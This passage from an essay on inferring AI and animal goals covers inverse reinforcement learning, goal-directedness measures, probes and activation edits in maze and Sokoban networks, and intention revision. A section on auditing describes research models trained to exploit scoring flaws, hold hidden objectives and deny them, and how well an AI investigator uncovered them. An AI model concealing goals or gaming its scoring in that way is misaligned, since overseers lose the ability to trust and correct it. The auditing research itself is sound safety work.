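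Another reply is to leave the agent's own actions out of the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they compute MEG, their score for goal-directedness. This stops the function from rewarding the robot's twitching directly, but someone still has to decide which effects of an action could count as its goal. If a camera films the robot and the observer's model includes the footage, the footage records every action, so a utility function can reward footage of twitching instead.

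Both replies are broadly right, because U only restates the policy. Nobody can write U down without already knowing what the agent will do, so it can't be used to predict anything. Cases where several informative goals fit the same behaviour are harder.

### What a policy reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. A reward fits if the agent could never expect more reward by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. If a mouse chooses once between left and right and goes right, we learn only that its reward for right is at least as high as its reward for left.

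A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good, so further observation can't rule it out. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) require a method to find the agent's reward only if that reward isn't constant, and they treat rewards that differ only in their zero point and unit as the same. Setting aside constant rewards is reasonable, because a mouse that didn't care about cheese would be very unlikely to go to it 100 times in a row. If it chose by tossing a coin each time, the probability would be less than one in 10³⁰. This argument does assume that an indifferent mouse chooses at random.

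Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward that fits the observed policy and makes it outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. But the agent may have a different reward that also fits.

### Three readings of one mouse

These results assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a "planner", which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. If a mouse always moves towards the cheese, at least three descriptions fit:

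| Reading | Reward for moving towards the cheese | Reward for moving away | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | moves towards the cheese whatever the reward |

All three readings predict the same move wherever the cheese is, so putting the mouse in a new grid won't show which one is right. Someone who wants to help the mouse should bring it cheese on the first reading and take the cheese away on the second, while on the third it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

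Scientists often choose between such rivals by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and show that this preference doesn't help here. Suppose the true description is a planner p that produces the policy when run on a reward R. A program for the indifferent reading can run p on R, label the result "planner" and add a reward of zero, which takes only a few extra lines. The anti-rational reading adds two minus signs to the true description.

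They also suspect that any description people would find reasonable is longer than the indifferent one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A policy includes what people would pay in each case, but a reasonable description must also include how much of the price was due to the bias. This part of the argument rests on the complexity of human biases, how much people disagree about what is rational, and the failure of everyone who has looked for a simple rule, so it isn't a proof.

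Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent reading about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the extreme versions in the table, but not the anti-rational counterpart of the true description, whose planner and reward are about as long as the originals.

Whether the anti-rational reading is a problem depends on what "reward" means. If it only means the quantity that steers an agent, maximising R and minimising −R are the same process with a different sign convention. They differ if the reward is supposed to be what is good for the mouse, or what a helper ought to promote. Armstrong and Mindermann have this second meaning in mind, and compare their result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Anyone who just wants to know what the mouse's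 behaviour is directed toward can exclude the anti-rational reading by definition.

Ordinary weakness of will is harder to deal with by definition. A woman who smokes every evening may want to smoke, or she may be giving in each time despite wanting to stop. Both descriptions fit her behaviour, and each combines a sensible goal with a believable planner.

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes may also be unable to tell which goal it has. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he can beat only if he has two particular cards. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. Her call is consistent with two goals that are opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting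 him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the two cards.

An observer who knows one half of such a pair can sometimes recover the other. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel about agents that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. An observer can use such an agent's policy to work out the probabilities with which its actions change the world, but only if the observer knows which goal the agent is pursuing each time.

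### Which ambiguities matter

An observer doesn't always need to identify a single reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in the observer's intended use.

Suppose a mouse walks from a hall to a doorway and then to some cheese, with a discount factor of 0.9. On one account, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is worth 0.9 from the hall. On another, it gets 0.9 for reaching the doorway and nothing for the cheese, but loses 0.1 for each step it lingers in the doorway and 1 for going back. Every possible course of events that starts in the hall has the same total value on both accounts, even though they seem to describe different goals. This is because the second account adds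 a bonus when the mouse enters the doorway, which is subtracted when it leaves. Changing a reward in this way is called potential shaping, and it never alters which policies are optimal, so nobody who wants to predict or help the mouse needs to choose between the two accounts.

Other ambiguities do matter. Put a mouse on ice, where it slides to the wrong side a quarter of the time, and suppose we somehow know that choosing right is worth exactly 0.75 to it and choosing left 0.25. Two very different goals fit:

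| | Wants the right-hand square | Wants the left-hand square, and loves sliding into it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses right, lands right | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses right, slides left | 0 | 3 |
| Chooses left, lands left | 0 | 1/3 |
| Chooses left, slides right | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing right on ice | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Choosing left on ice | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Choosing right on sand | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing left on sand | 0 | 1/3 |

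The two mice, which have different goals, behave identically on the ice but go in opposite directions once sand stops them from sliding. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen very generally. If we know only what each action is worth in one environment, the rewards consistent with those values can give an action any value in another environment wherever its effects differ.

The proof relies on letting the reward depend on both the action and where it leads. If the mouse cares only about the square it lands on, the two values on ice allow only one solution, which is 1 for the right-hand square and 0 for the left. This small restriction on what goals can be about removes the ambiguity in this case, but we would need some reason to think that the mouse doesn't also care how it gets there, for example because it enjoys sliding.

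Asking someone to compare two stretches of behaviour can reveal more about their goal than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues find that a judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are, whereas a perfect judge's choices show only which is better. This inference works only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern exactly.

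### Letting the observer build the maze

Experiments help most when the observer can choose the environments. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y and pass through it when that adds no steps. Observing the agent in two more mazes settles the question. In one, it shows that it also likes y, and in the other, it goes to y instead of x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

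If the observer can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh prove that a short series of experiments recovers the whole reward:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Keep the state it prefers from each pair, and repeat until only the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until it is indifferent.

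For 1,000 states, this takes about ten environments to find the best state, another ten to find the worst, and seven more to place the utilities of all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last step uses gambles to measure utilities, as in the utility theorem.

Amin and Singh admit that no real observer has that much control. For an observer who can only put up walls in a maze, they propose always choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They prove that this method does almost as well as the best possible strategy while needing only slightly more experiments.

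Both methods assume that the agent keeps the same reward throughout, understands each new environment and acts optimally in it. They depend heavily on the last assumption, because an anti-rational agent would choose just as consistently, and the observer would infer the reverse of its actual reward scale.

### Predicting what an agent will do elsewhere

Often the observer can't run experiments and has only records. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far such records narrow down what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume the observer knows the agent's utility and the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the old environment. They leave open the agent's model of how those effects come about.

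Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. In the records, 40% of patients get better with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1. Suppose the patients also start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two causal models match the records perfectly but predict different results after this change. In one, 20% of patients would get better with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1. In the other, 80% would get better with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1. We can't tell which model the AI uses, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

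The records narrow the possible range of treatment 1's advantage, as the AI sees it, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range were above zero, we could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. That is more likely when most patients in the records already had the blood pressure that the new drug produces, but in the example only 40% did.

If the AI's goal is also unknown, and nothing is assumed about how that goal relates to the recorded outcome, the range is again −1 to 1, so the records can't help predict what the AI will do. If at least 90% of the patients recorded as getting better also count as better by the AI's own standard, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. A rough idea of the goal therefore narrows the range, but it has to come from somewhere other than the records.

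*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but conflict elsewhere. Training an agent for one goal can produce an agent that performs perfectly in those environments but competently pursues the other goal outside them, much as some CoinRun agents ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### Missing cheese, kinds of cheese and rival mice

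Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about measuring goal-directedness would remain even with more data. They present several cases against MacDermott and colleagues' definition in particular.

One is the grid without cheese, where a mouse that seeks cheese behaves just like one that wanders. Rajcic and Søgaard say that, under the definition, any agent is directed toward anything it can't influence, but MEG is 0 in this grid whatever the mouse does. They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours tie. That's true, but they tie at the bottom of the scale, which is the right result for a measure of evidence. The same answer applies to their example of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes.

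It is harder to tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece. If two descriptions of the goal always coincide in the grid, MEG gives both the same score. The score for a stated goal is no less objective as a result, but it can't single out one goal. Experiments will never rule out every alternative, but an observer can stop testing once the remaining candidates yield the same predictions wherever the observer needs them. The mouse's goal may itself be no more precise than what those candidates have in common.

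In the last case, two mice smell the same cheese, see each other's decisions and move at the same moment. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal graph contains a loop. If the mice are competing, each must also guess the other's intentions. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. Exact solutions to such games quickly become impractical to compute, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

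The loop comes from how the case is described, because neither mouse can respond to a decision that the other is making at the same instant. If they take turns, the loop disappears. An observer can also score one mouse without solving the game, by recording how the other mouse behaves, treating that behaviour as part of the environment and computing MEG as usual. The resulting score may be a poor guide to what happens once the other mouse changes its strategy. But even if nobody could compute MEG in this case, it might still have a definite value.

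Rajcic and Søgaard's better argument is that every measure depends on the model that the observer brings to it.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, develop that thought into a general claim. On the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that we can judge each of these only relative to a choice that is itself arbitrary, and they call the four choices together a reference frame:

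- A person's boundary may or may not include the stick they are holding.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method.
- Every system fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a reward of zero fits anything.
- A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of policy counts.

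Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

There is a good case that judgements about agency depend on a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but choosing a frame fixes the speed, and physics has rules for converting between frames. Nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency, so the comparison with physics is only suggestive.

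The claim about goals is the weakest of the four. A working thermostat and one with its output stuck on one setting can both be described as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C, but only the working one responds when someone opens a window. An experiment can favour one frame over another when they predict different behaviour. If they predict the same behaviour under every change anyone could make, they may differ only in notation, like the two accounts of the mouse in the doorway. The choice about the stick is different because no experiment can settle where the person ends, but we rarely need to know that to find out what the person is trying to do.

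### What would single out a goal

Experiments that change an agent's environment can distinguish between many possible goals, if the agent's goal stays the same and the agent notices the changes. Either condition can fail. For example, a mouse may get full partway through an experiment, and its next few choices are then weaker evidence of how much it likes cheese. An observer can reduce this problem by returning the mouse to an earlier maze and checking that it still behaves as before.

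An observer can separate goals from beliefs by controlling what the agent knows. If the observer shows Alice that Bob has the two cards that beat her and she calls anyway, she isn't trying to win the money on this hand. This assumes that she believes what she sees, a small assumption that the observer can test in other situations.

The assumption about competence is much harder to justify. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of how behaviour follows from a reward are wrong in most applications. A common model treats mistakes as random noise. Under that model, each lapse by the woman who smokes every evening would count as further evidence that she wants to smoke, so more data would only increase confidence in a wrong answer.

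People nevertheless infer one another's goals constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. The shared assumptions could still be false, but researchers can partly check them. They could give people tasks with a prize that nearly everyone wants, measure what kinds of mistakes they make, and use the results to interpret choices where the goal is unknown. This method still assumes that people want the prize, but that is far more plausible than assuming they never make systematic mistakes.

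The problem hardly arises for some programs. An engineer who wrote a chess program's search procedure knows its planner and can work backwards from its moves to how it values positions. Nobody wrote the planner of a trained neural network, so an observer has to make assumptions about its competence or look for evidence inside the network.

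## What experiments on trained AI systems reveal about their goals

Researchers can record every number a neural network computes as it runs, change any of them, and see how the network's behavior changes. They can't do this with a person, so trained networks are a good place to test whether a goal is a state inside a system that someone could find and read, or only a pattern in the system's behavior.

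In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Davidson let the interpreter use only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Lederman and Mahowald describe interpretationism, a view in Davidson's spirit, which holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system needn't be conscious or intelligent.

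Two mice could behave identically in every possible maze even if one works out a route to the cheese and the other looks up each move in a vast table. Interpretationists seemingly have to say that both want the cheese, but anyone who thinks a goal is an inner state can deny that.

### Unwilling or unable

Behaviour reveals more about an agent's goal if the observer knows what the agent could have done. Suppose two mice each go to the cheese 80% of the time. The first mouse's sense of smell points it to the correct side only 80% of the time, so it couldn't do better. The second mouse can always smell where the cheese is, so its misses suggest that it pursues the cheese less strongly. An observer who records only where the cheese is and where each mouse goes will give both the same MEG score, 0.19.

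Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the agent's abilities − random performance)

The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the other scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

They applied the formula to eight language models that stacked blocks in a simulated world. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. The score comes from four steps:

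1. Ask the model, as a task of its own, to find the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. Simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This gives the best performance with the model's abilities.
3. Simulate a builder that picks two blocks at random.
4. Compare both with the towers the model really built.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while random events disturbed its actions.

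No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

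Everitt and colleagues tested whether long conversations caused models to perform below their abilities. They gave the Gemini models the same subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had the whole task at once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models that Everitt and colleagues tested, all since replaced by stronger ones, often did worse than they could have, but it is less clear that they were unwilling to do better. Leading a model through the subtasks does not shorten the work, but it tells the model when to measure. If a model measures well when asked but misjudges how much precision a tower needs, it lacks a skill rather than a motive. Everitt and colleagues reply that, according to the logs, the models nearly always took the right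 approach. They also point out that the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may skip measurements because it is also pursuing brevity.

### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. They gave it a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

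The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model simply tends to move toward a certain corner.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The 75% figure is limited evidence that the key attracted the model, because only about 3% of moves were non-optimal and a wrong move chosen at random would often go towards the key too. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time,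 which suggests a preference, though taking that route added no steps.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. Its moves would look the same whether getting the key was one of its goals or it wrongly expected to need the key for a locked door. A follow-up experiment could test this by telling the model that it is already carrying a key. If it went for the key only because it expected a locked door, it should then leave the second key alone.

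### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square. The probe then classified the square as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produces a map.

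The probe labelled about 70 to 75% of squares correctly, but it marked several squares around the true goal as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the right one. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations scored 39% on grids where the better probe reached 76%.

Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the map decoded by the probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This would be a good way to separate inability from unwillingness, but their other figures give some reason to doubt it. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, and only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded one. If the probe had recovered the map the model acts on, the moves should fit the decoded map better. Arghal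 and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the requirement that the probe choose one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves did fit the decoded maps better than the real grid, but more candidates also make any move more likely to count as right.

A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. Reasoning changed what both probes could find:

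| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Next move predicted correctly | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better on activations from before reasoning, predicting all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning thus seems to replace a rough representation of the whole route with a more precise one of the next step. By the end of its reasoning, though, the model has usually written down its choice of move, so the probe may be recovering a decision that anyone could read.

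More importantly, a probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. The map was in the prompt, so we would expect the activations to contain some of it even if the network relied on other cues to choose its actions.

To test whether the model uses its map of the grid, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, didn't change the model's moves. Doing it in every layer at once did change them, but only at the text of the grid or right before the answer, which is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that these states cause the behaviour.

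### Looking for goal-directedness in general

An earlier study, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a network pursues any goal, without specifying which one. It assumes that an agent trained on rare rewards has to look further ahead than one that gets constant feedback. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every word or word fragment in a text, while others learned from only one, chosen at random. A classifier learned to use their activations to distinguish the two kinds, and it still worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems.

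The classifier found a real difference, but the copies may differ only in how much training changed them. A copy that learns from one fragment per text gets far less feedback, so training probably changed it less. The experiment doesn't show that it pursued anything more single-mindedly.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that searching a system's internal states can reveal its goals, because two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal states. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers set during training. The classifiers did no better than chance.

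That result doesn't carry over easily to probes. Researchers can reorder the units in a network's hidden layers without changing what the network does, so the same solution can appear as very different lists of weights. This isn't a problem for a probe trained on the activations of one network, but researchers may have to train a new probe for each new network.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal depends partly on the outside world. Their example is a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Nobody could tell from the mouse's brain alone that the yellow thing is cheese. But the brain might show that the mouse is after yellow things, which would better predict what it will do when someone puts a lemon in the maze.

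### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) went further and changed the internal states of a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much like the CoinRun players that ran past the coin. Three measurements of how far the cheese is from the corner and from the fork where the routes divide predicted where the mouse went in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

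A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In eleven channels, the activations are high where the cheese is. When Mini and colleagues raised a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse better than any edit, so the network must also represent the cheese's location in ways the researchers didn't find.

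Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the edit seems to change where the network locates the cheese, which is more like a belief than a goal. It resembles changing a delivery drone's map. If someone changed the goal instead, the channels would still point to the real cheese, but the mouse would go somewhere else.

Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", which would identify both the proposition a network represents and the network's attitude toward it. Finding concepts isn't enough to identify the proposition, because a network in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, the network could believe it, aim at it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. The eleven channels represent the proposition that the cheese is in a certain place,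 and the attitude that best fits the evidence is belief.

### Changing a plan

The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

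The researchers' probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if the network was still computing them.

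Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also altered the activations using random numbers of a similar size.

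| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe's values | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random values | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe's values | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random values | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random values sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. The probe's values worked much better, which is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads.

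In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan in a similar network without using a probe. Individual channels represent directions. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can form.

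Wiping what 37 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%, while wiping 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels for box and agent movement, and in 88.1% of cases this got the agent to make a different move of their choosing. They found the same kind of structure in four other networks they had trained separately. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry that goals might take a different form in every system, though all five networks had the same design.

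A plan in these networks is definite, researchers can read it, and they know a good deal about how it changes. That makes it a much better candidate for a stored intention than a component a programmer has labelled "purpose".

The researchers changed the Sokoban agent's plan but not its goal. In the edited levels, the agent still pushed every box onto a target and only took longer. Some of the network's channels mark where the targets are, but that again looks like a belief. The agent probably aims for the targets because the network's weights start routes there and work backwards. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. On that account, the Sokoban plan is active and the goal is standing. Making the agent want the boxes somewhere else, rather than just mistake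 another square for a target, might require changing the weights.

### Auditing models that hide something

A goal is harder to find if the system conceals it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised a game in which teams of researchers examined a language model that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams worked out its hidden objective.

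People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model, could question a model at length, using ordinary chat and at most one extra tool per run, and then make ten guesses.

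| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| answers whose first words someone else has chosen | 51.6% |
| a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model prepared the inputs. When the investigator had to prepare them itself, the same three methods were no better than chat. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models that had the stronger training against confessing.

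In one case, the investigator had to discover that a model opposed AI regulation, and succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. Success rose to 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, which turned up features related to AI governance and regulation. These features revealed the topic but not the model's attitude to it, so the investigator still had to ask the model about particular laws. Chalmers describes this gap between a concept and an attitude.

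These results don't show that behaviour is the better place to look for hidden goals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant, and a more capable one might do better. Several of the 14 behaviours also aren't goals in any ordinary sense. One model, for example, becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, and a behaviour like that may not reflect any aim inside the model.

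### An experiment that could decide the question

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those kinds. Even if they are right, their argument covers only the intentions that give words meaning, so experiments could still find other kinds, such as the Sokoban network's plan for its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose a more testable standard that considers both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the room as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

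If a goal is a state inside the system, that state should predict what the system does in new settings, and changing it should redirect the system. A component labelled "purpose" has to pass much the same test, but in a trained network researchers must first find the state. They could start with a case where they already know the goal, such as a network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to whichever object an instruction names. They would look for a state that differs between "fetch the cheese" and "fetch the key", and use it to predict which object the mouse will head for in mazes unlike any used to find that state. If they then replaced the cheese state with the key state halfway through a run, the mouse should turn towards the key, and the channels that track the two objects should stay the same. As with a labelled component, they could then block the usual way to the key to rule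 out a stored route, and correct the mouse's map to rule out a belief.

Success here would still be the easy case, because the state might simply be a copy of the instruction. A goal that nobody named, such as the top right corner for the maze mouse, is a harder case. If repeated attempts found no state representing that goal in the mouse's network, but "it wants the corner" still predicted where the mouse went, that would favour the interpretationists, at least for that network.

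Interpretationists could also accept the opposite result, saying that the state merely explains why the behavioural pattern holds. Identifying the state would still help to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well, such as whether GPT-OSS-20B picks up a useless key because its goal is to get keys or because it expects a door.

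## When an agent should keep, drop or revise an intention

The Sokoban network has an obvious reason to erase part of a planned route when the route runs into an obstacle, but it is often less clear when an agent should give up a plan. Suppose a traveller has decided to fly home on Sunday. If she compares all the flights again every hour, her decision saves her no thought, and her friends can't safely arrange to meet her at the airport. If she never reconsiders, she will go to the airport even if the airline has cancelled the flight. An intention, meaning a commitment to do something later, is useful only if the agent reconsiders it sometimes but not constantly.

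### Repairing a plan

Van Zee and colleagues give rules for part of this problem. Bobby, the household robot, stays committed to his intentions as long as his database is coherent. It is coherent if his beliefs allow the preconditions of all his intended actions to hold in one course of events.

Learning a new fact can make an agent's intentions incoherent. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon, then learns that he can't afford both. He has to drop one of these intentions. In one method that van Zee and colleagues describe, the agent keeps the intention scheduled for the earlier time, so Bobby buys the food.

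A new intention can also force an agent to drop old ones. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food in the morning and cook in the afternoon. Someone then tells him to buy cleaning equipment in the afternoon. He already knows that he can't afford both purchases, and he can't cook and shop at the same time, so he drops both old intentions and keeps only the new one.

In every case, the database updates its beliefs about the world first, without regard to what Bobby intends. This prevents wishful thinking, such as concluding that he has the money because he means to spend it. The database then adjusts the intentions according to five postulates:

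- The result is coherent.
- If the new intention is coherent with the beliefs on its own, it goes in, even if every old intention has to go.
- If the new intention fits with all the old ones, Bobby keeps them all.
- No intention appears that was neither old nor new.
- Bobby drops no more than he has to, so putting back anything he dropped would break coherence.

Which intentions an agent keeps can depend on whether it considers a new fact and a new intention together. In another example, someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after seeing the dentist, and also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If she considers both changes at once, she keeps the appointment and replaces the meal with the film. If she deals with the new fact first, she may cancel the appointment to save the meal, then drop the meal for the film. An agent that revises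 its plans too soon can therefore lose an intention it could have kept.

Van Zee and colleagues prove a representation theorem for all methods of revision that meet the postulates. Each method ranks the ways the world might be up to some fixed time by how plausible they are. For example, Bobby might find it most plausible that he can afford both purchases, next that he can afford either one but not both, and least that he can afford neither. When he learns that he can't afford both, he moves to the most plausible possibility left. A selection function then determines which intentions he keeps.

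The theorem is informative about beliefs because it reduces a list of rules to a single ranking. It adds little about intentions because its conditions on the selection function restate the five postulates. Bobby can't use the theorem to decide whether food matters more than cleaning equipment.

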